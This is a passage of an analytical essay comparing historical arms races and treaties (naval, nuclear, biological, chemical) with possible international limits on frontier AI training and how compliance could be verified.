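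A government could also decide in advance what level of danger would justify slowing down. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk, and giving companies incentives to move resources into safer work if the research crosses one. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides. But a threshold would base the decision on what American AI can do, so a new Chinese model, or a scare like the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, would not by itself be a reason to delay slowing down.

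## What the naval and nuclear arms races show about restraint

The missile gap was a false alarm in a nuclear arms race that lasted about four decades and ended in deep cuts. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships and never agreed to stop. In 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limits on battleships that lasted until 1936. Only governments bought battleships and nuclear missiles, so these races are an imperfect guide to AI. But they show when rivals have held back, and how they got around the limits they accepted.

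### Action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in a Quaker ambulance unit during the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. In the notation of *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, they are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients α and β measure how much the cost and fatigue of its own arms restrain each side. The terms g and h stand for grievances, and are positive if a side is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

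Arms spending settles at a steady level if αβ is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose both sides have a reaction of 0.1, a fatigue of 0.2 and a grievance of 1, and each spends 20 a year. The rival's spending raises a side's own spending by 2 a year, the cost of its own arms lowers it by 4, and the grievance raises it by 1, so spending falls by 1 a year. If each side spent only 5, spending would rise by 0.5 a year. In both cases, each side ends up spending 10 a year.

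If reaction is instead 0.2 and fatigue 0.1, two sides that each spend 10 will each raise their spending by 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 a year at first. The yearly increase grows as spending rises, and each side's spending triples to 30 in about seven years.

An arms race can escalate without limit even if neither side has a grievance. Suppose the reaction stays at 0.2 and the fatigue at 0.1, but both countries are content, with g and h at −1. Spending then stays level if both start at exactly 10, rises if both start above that, and falls if both start below. Two contented countries at 12 each would keep building. If both cut to 9, they would keep disarming, but if only one cut while the other stayed at 12, it would have to go below 8 to reverse the race. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

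He also tried a version in which each side reacts to the difference between the two levels. That version always settles down, so he concluded that it could not describe real arms races. But it assumes that each side only wants to match the other. If both insist on being well ahead, no pair of levels can satisfy both, and the race can again escalate without limit.

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The increases fitted his line very closely, but he had only four data points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) points out that arms firms and their allies in government could produce the same growth in each country without any reaction to a rival. Some scholars think these domestic causes explain most build-ups. Surveys of later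 research found limited evidence that countries' spending follows equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not consider them laws of nature.

### Why Britain and Germany could not agree

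Germany began its build-up with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, so that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal. Britain was slow to react. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906.

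In 1908, Germany raised its building rate to four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) a year. The British suspected that it was secretly building faster, while many Germans feared a surprise attack. After a public scare in 1909, Britain began a huge shipbuilding programme and raised taxes to pay for it.

The two governments discussed limits several times, most notably when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept a disadvantage. Britain wanted to keep its clear superiority while spending less, while Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war and rejected the weaker assurance the British cabinet was willing to give.

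Domestic politics made agreement even harder. Successive German chancellors and most civilian foreign-policy officials supported a deal, but Tirpitz could block it. In both countries, shipbuilders wanted orders, and navy leagues, newspapers and political parties had turned the fleet into a symbol of national strength.

Money decided the naval race. Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 modern capital ships built or under construction. Germany had 26, but Tirpitz's ratio would have required it to have 30. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) recalled that the English had at first doubted that Germany could build a first-class fleet on its limited budget. They were largely right. Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision to go to war, but it left a distrust that made diplomacy harder.

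### The bargain of 1922

By 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building larger fleets, and all three were short of money. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In 1921, the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent and the Japanese economy by more than 8 percent.

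US President Warren Harding had wanted to finish the ships his predecessor had ordered, but Congress pushed him into calling a conference. He planned to make a generous offer and, if the other countries refused it, to blame them and keep building. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates on the first day by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 capital ships, some still under construction.

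The treaty that followed, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), fixed the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With some exceptions, the signatories could not start building new capital ships for ten years.

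Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of American strength but got 60. In return for Japan accepting less, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Hughes made this concession willingly because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases. Without them, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes a diplomatic historian who concluded that the treaty gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

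The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it began and finished a ship, and battleships were too big to hide. During the negotiations, American code-breakers read Japan's diplomatic cables, which helped Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes learn what the Japanese government would accept.

### Cruisers, and the end of the limits

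The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies soon competed to build them. At the 1927 Geneva talks, which collapsed, the Americans wanted fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted more, smaller ones with 6-inch guns, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

After the stock-market crash of October 1929, governments believed that cutting spending would restore prosperity, and warships were easy to cut. At London in 1930, Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. Japan accepted slightly less than 70 percent of American strength in cruisers, destroyers and other smaller ships, and little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The Americans softened this by agreeing to finish their last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan would still have about 72 percent of their strength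 in that class in 1935. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy.

Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to overcome naval opposition to the London treaty. A gunman shot him soon after he won final approval for it, and he died months later. Over the next few years, opponents of the treaties drove supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

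In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Treaty. Britain and the United States refused Japan's demand for naval equality, and the Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year, after 13 years in force, and the main London limits expired with them, after six.

A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute blames British and American leaders as well as the Japanese admirals. The British and Americans put little effort into the last conference, partly because they were confident of winning a race. Views on the economics of arms spending had also changed. In the 1920s, politicians believed that cutting it helped the economy, but by 1936 building warships looked like a way out of the Depression. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the treaties, stresses that they covered too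 few regions and kinds of weapon.

Japan's navy gave up a treaty that worked in its favor. The treaty restricted Japan's shipbuilding, but it also kept a much richer rival from arming the western Pacific. The National Interest notes that Japan's naval leaders saw only the restrictions.

### Building the bomb after the threat had gone

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build a bomb in time to use it in the war. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near success. The project continued after this discovery and after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

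Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because its original purpose no longer applied. Almost nobody joined him. He later recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. By then, the government had also spent most of $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

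The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, so the race still had an opponent. But the project did not slow down when the fear that had justified its speed was found to be mistaken. Richardson's critics would see this as a build-up that had acquired its own momentum.

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed a plan to the United Nations to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It could inspect any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishing a country that broke the rules. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would destroy them once the system was working.

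The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and then agree on controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project and open its territory while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check what a closed country was doing. The UN commission voted for Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

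A better sequence of steps probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had little reason to trust an authority he expected the Americans to dominate.

### Counting missiles that were not there

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they estimated that it had 10 to 25. The actual number was about four, while the United States had dozens.

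The forecast was wrong because much of it was guesswork. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for high estimates. John F. Kennedy then used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

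Satellites corrected the error. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier spy-plane flights combined. In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara acknowledged in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

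In Richardson's equations, each side reacts to the other's real level of arms. But the Americans reacted partly to an imagined number of Soviet weapons, and the Soviet Union then had a real American build-up to match.

### What the nuclear treaties limited

Agreement became possible during the 1960s. The main treaties were:

| Treaty | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests only underground | Since October 1963 |
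| SALT I Interim Agreement | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | October 1972 to October 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | October 1972 to June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | June 1988 to August 2019 |
| START I | 6,000 long-range warheads each | December 1994 to December 2009 |
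| New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | February 2011 to February 2026 |

The test ban came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Radioactive fallout in milk had also alarmed parents. Both governments could detect tests in the air from far away, but they could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. The two governments therefore left underground testing out of the treaty, and most American nuclear tests took place after it.

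SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was drawing level with the United States in long-range missiles. Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the Soviets had not felt ready to discuss limits until they caught up. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the 1972 agreements barred each from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its own missiles from them.

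The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because they would have encouraged both sides to build more missiles. If one country could shoot down 100 missiles, the other could restore its threat by adding 100 more, often for less than the defence had cost. American support for missile defence was also weak. In 1969, the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate over the programme.

SALT I had a gap much like the one for cruisers in 1922. It froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A Minuteman silo that had held one warhead could now hold three, and the largest Soviet missiles carried ten. The world's stockpile of warheads grew from about 40,000 in the early 1970s to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Both sides kept to the freeze after it expired, and then mostly to the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never approved. The United States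 abandoned those limits in 1986.

Several things changed before the INF Treaty. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 to counter Soviet ones, and a NATO exercise that November alarmed Soviet commanders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. He and Ronald Reagan declared that year that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their talks in Iceland in 1986 broke down over Reagan's planned missile-defence system, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. Gorbachev then agreed to a separate deal on the shorter-range missiles.

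The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. The treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The United States also complained that China was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked.

The world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads today, according to Ferguson. The treaties account for only part of the fall from 70,000. START I required the two sides to remove launchers but not to dismantle warheads. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching public promises, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War had removed most of the reason for keeping them.

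### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Inspections had already ended in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

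Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a better treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 warheads each and projects that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join talks because its stockpile is so much smaller, and Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

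Soon after New START expired, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) discussed, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a reported informal deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. The two militaries also reopened a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. But in late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

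On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev declaration at a meeting in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

China has treated being behind in nuclear weapons as a reason to refuse limits, as the Soviet Union did before it caught up. This counts against Ferguson's hopeful argument that China should want AI arms control now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. Japan did accept a smaller fleet in 1922, but it got the limit on bases in return and knew that the United States could easily outbuild it.

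### Whether treaties only recorded what states wanted

A sceptic can argue that none of these treaties restrained anyone, because governments sign limits they would have kept to anyway and leave when they no longer want them. In the 1920s, Winston Churchill similarly regarded treaty limits as pleasant but unnecessary, because he thought economic circumstances and common sense were what really limited navies. *Factors Affecting Arms Control*, a study of agreements between the world wars, quotes one analyst who compared naval limitation to Prohibition, another "noble experiment" that failed.

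Much evidence supports this view. All three main naval powers needed to save money in 1921, and a U.S. Navy history calls finance the largest motive for the treaty. The treaty set no limit on the number of large cruisers, but Congress at first paid for only two of the eight it authorised. The United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976, although the ABM Treaty allowed the country to keep it. The test ban allowed both sides to keep testing underground.

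The rush to build cruisers, the one large class of surface warship whose numbers the treaty left open, is evidence that navies had not simply lost interest in competing. The extra warheads added to each missile after 1972 are similar evidence about the nuclear powers. In both cases the limits changed what states built, even if they saved less money than their supporters had hoped.

The sceptic also overlooks the difference between wanting to stop and wanting to stop if the other side does. Harding was ready to continue building if Britain and Japan rejected his offer. The Soviet Union would hardly have destroyed 1,846 missiles if NATO had kept all of its own. In Richardson's example of two countries at 12 each, neither has a quarrel with the other, yet both keep building until they cut together. Even a treaty that only records a wish both sides share can allow them to act on it.

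Treaties were much less useful once a government's aims had changed. Japan left the naval system when it wanted to dominate East Asia, and the United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. But Japan first had to give two years' notice, and the United States six months'. Franklin Roosevelt was already building the American fleet up to its treaty limits, and once Japan gave notice, he knew he would soon be free to exceed them.

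Governments were also often divided, so it is misleading to speak of what a state wants. The German chancellor wanted a naval deal in 1912, but Tirpitz was strong enough to stop it. At the Washington conference in 1921, diplomats made the decisions and limited the admirals to technical advice. Hamaguchi overruled the Japanese navy in 1930 with the emperor's support, but by 1936, after a barely averted coup, nobody in Tokyo dared to overrule it.

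## When states give up a weapon, and whether AI meets the conditions

The naval treaties limited ships that spies could count, and the superpowers limited long-range missiles once satellites could photograph the silos. Agreements that need inspectors are much rarer. Political scientists have tried to explain why, and their explanations suggest which limits on AI could work.

### What inspectors might see

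*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because inspectors sent to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the bases they visit. The paper considers the fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes an easy target.

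In their model, state A monitors state B, which can secretly try to build a weapon. An agreement saves both sides the cost of competing, and A can use the saving to reward B for complying. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt, or if B succeeds and the weapon becomes known.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is worth 10 to B and that B gives up 1 to make a secret attempt. The attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and success is worth 50. Cheating then brings B an average gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If A detects failed attempts with probability τ, B loses the reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9τ, an average loss of 1 + 9τ. B complies if this loss is at least 4, so τ must be at least one third. If the chance of success is 20 percent and nothing else changes, the gain from cheating rises to 9 and τ must be at least 87.5 percent.

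Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than half of attempts would also show A how to defeat B easily. B would refuse those inspections, so the two sides could reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second. If inspections revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the two sides could make detection certain.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.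 American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman think that the United States and Iraq would have avoided war if inspections had not threatened Saddam. That claim is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and some American officials wanted Saddam gone anyway. But the case shows that a government with no banned weapons can have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Britain similarly resisted inspections of armies and air forces between the world wars, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material.

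Negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk of exposing weapons secrets by limiting what inspections reveal. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

None of this helps if one side doesn't want an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also says that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also puts willingness first, and describes little of it today. But willingness can change quickly. Vaynman argues in her latest book that a new leader or social unrest can create an opening, according to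 New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Telling a weapon from a product

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they will see more secrets when they do. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed drones, for example, could also learn how many military drones it could make in wartime.

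Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, lasers: states avoid inspections or restrict them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, modern spacecraft: a "dead zone" for agreements |

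A technology can move between these groups. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. In 1967, the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection of satellites. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk.

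Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and doing so could reveal a great deal about other weapons and products.

This is a plausible extension of their theory, but they did not test it. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and now describe AI as a technology of that kind. Only five of their technologies fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, has a treaty.

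### Germs, gas and lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, to help turn diseases such as anthrax and plague into weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

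Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. These are the two problems Vaynman and Volpe describe.

They treat the convention as support for their theory because it was so hard to verify. But if both a missing treaty and a weak one count as support, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. The convention also shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check. Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The United States therefore gave up little by accepting the ban, and the ban did not restrain the Soviet Union.

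The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has inspectors who visit military sites and commercial chemical plants. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

Chemicals have many civilian uses, but chemical weapons had a narrow military role, so inspectors could check them without learning much about the rest of an army. Trade secrets were a bigger worry, and chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections. A plant may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. American companies also had a reason to want the United States to join. Perry World House estimates that they could have lost $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets.

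Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but inspections did not stop it from using chemical weapons again. Inspectors established what had happened, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. Verification can expose a violation, but other states still have to be willing and able to punish it.

In 1995, states adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It bans their use and transfer, and it has no inspectors. In the month the protocol was adopted, the US Army cancelled a laser weapon that could have blinded soldiers. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

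Vaynman and Volpe put laser weapons among the technologies that are easy to tell apart, which is questionable because a laser that only dazzles at long range can blind someone standing closer. A simpler explanation for the ban on blinding lasers is that armies gave up very little. They kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and jamming sensors, and they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Many people also found deliberately blinding soldiers horrifying.

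### Whether limits on AI are desirable and feasible

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon seems compared with how horrible it seems. A weapon may seem horrible because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or threatens the social or political order. Feasibility depends on how many states have to take part and whether they can agree on a clear line, keep to it themselves, check that others do and enforce the agreement.

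Governments wanted a ban on blinding lasers enough to make up for the lack of inspections. Biological weapons also seemed horrible and of doubtful use to the Americans, but Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in them, and nobody could check what the Soviets were doing. These criteria explain old cases better than they predict new ones, because it is hard to know in advance how governments will weigh a weapon's usefulness against its horror.

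AI as a whole does badly on nearly every criterion. It is very useful, people cannot agree on what counts as AI, and many countries can build some form of it. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think that agreements on particular military uses are more realistic than a general ban.

A limit on the largest training runs, which produce new frontier models, looks more feasible. States could define the limit as a maximum number of calculations, and only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, could exceed it. Governments would favor the limit only if they feared the resulting models more than they wanted them, and they would then need a way to check compliance.

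### How to check a training run

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. If states banned any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in 29 days. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes use.

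Researchers have proposed checking such a limit in roughly these steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later confirm that it is still in the data centre where its owner says it is.
2. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity use can reveal sites that nobody has declared.
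3. **Record the work.** The chips, or devices attached to the cables between them, regularly save a "hash" of the data they are processing. A hash is a short code that would change if the data changed but does not reveal the data. It stops the developer from inventing a different record later.
4. **Repeat a sample.** Inspectors choose moments at random. The developer supplies the data for those moments to a small computer that both sides have checked, which repeats the calculations and reports only whether they match the hashes and the declared purpose.
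5. **Account for the remaining time.** Inspectors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done, to make sure that a secret run isn't hidden in time that the developer reported as idle.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early verification scheme in which chips save occasional snapshots of the model and inspectors rerun parts of its training. A modest sample can be enough to detect a violation. If a forbidden run takes up 1 percent of the recorded work, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding part of it, since the chance that every check misses it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

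*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin School, examined whether states that distrust each other could verify agreements on AI. It found that they probably could verify some rules on large-scale development and use without revealing their most sensitive information, though this would take more research and engineering.

Baker and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion shortly afterwards in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent verification methods. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the devices still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

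These designs resemble the missile-factory sensor because they are meant to reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. They also avoid part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection. A limit on computing power applies to every large training run, so inspectors don't need to know whether a model is for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman mention a more extreme version in a footnote. Between the wars, the great powers could have made land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. A limit on large training runs would cost much less, but it would still delay civilian uses of AI along with military ones.

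### Where the checks fail

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on the computing power used to train AI. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. States would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more companies and universities under inspection. AI systems that do AI research could make the problem worse, because much of what they discover would be ideas and code, which satellites can't see.

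Small sites would also become more dangerous. A hidden data centre with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to train a model using 10²⁶ calculations. After two years of progress in algorithms, it could train an equally capable model in one year. Newer chips would shorten the time further, and several hidden sites could work together over the internet, with some loss of efficiency. Counting new chips would help, but companies have already bought millions, and smugglers have moved some without leaving reliable records.

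Checks on training also do little about what happens afterwards. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy or steal. Its owner can often get better results without training a larger model, by running it longer on each problem or running many copies. Inspectors could monitor this use in large data centres with similar devices, but they could not monitor a small model running on a drone.

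Each side would have to trust the equipment too. China might suspect that an American-designed chip was sending information to Washington, and American companies would have the same worry about devices that Chinese engineers helped design. The CIA used inspections in Iraq to spy, so governments have good reason to be concerned.

The proposals are therefore most convincing for a temporary limit on very large training runs, which might gain a few years. They are much less convincing for a permanent ban on dangerous AI or for any rule that depends on knowing what an army does with its software.

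### A cartel in place of a treaty

Contributors to the Perry World House collection broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit artificial general intelligence. In one chapter, Vaynman and Volpe reject an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's armed forces, but AI inspectors would learn far more.

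They propose that governments keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI and stop trying to limit AI itself. Policy has created such differences before. In the early 1960s, the superpowers launched military missiles and civilian rockets from similar pads. They later moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, which also made them easy to tell apart from civilian rockets.

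Vaynman and Volpe want a small group of leading states and companies, an "AI cartel", to set common rules for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, use special hardware, run on separate networks and produce explanations of their decisions that a person can follow. Auditors would check that the systems met these requirements. Countries outside the group would have to accept the same rules to buy its military AI.

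AI companies might join to keep their access to government contracts, just as chemical companies supported inspections to protect their markets. Leading companies might also welcome the rules if they make it harder for new competitors to enter, though others might not.

Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if nobody could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brought only a limited advantage, and the first country to build general AI could not use its lead to eliminate its rivals. Many supporters of racing expect that lead to be decisive. If they are right, the cartel would fail when countries most needed it.

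The rules would also be easy to evade. A government that wanted to hide a weapon would leave out the watermark, so the system would work only if auditors could find unmarked weapons, which is the original problem. Watermarks would be more useful for preventing misunderstandings between states that wanted to avoid them. They also wouldn't stop a company from building an uncontrollable civilian model.

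Karl Mueller, another contributor, suggests three ways to deter a country that is losing the race from attacking its rival's AI facilities: protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance, including talks between the United States and China on shared risks. These measures can conflict, because hardening a data centre against attack makes a rival less sure that it could respond if the data centre's owner misused the AI.

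### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Governments have discussed one military use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, many military drones leave those decisions to a human operator, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

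The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the blinding-laser protocol. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. A group of government experts finished three years of work on September 5, 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called significantly watered down. The experts agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

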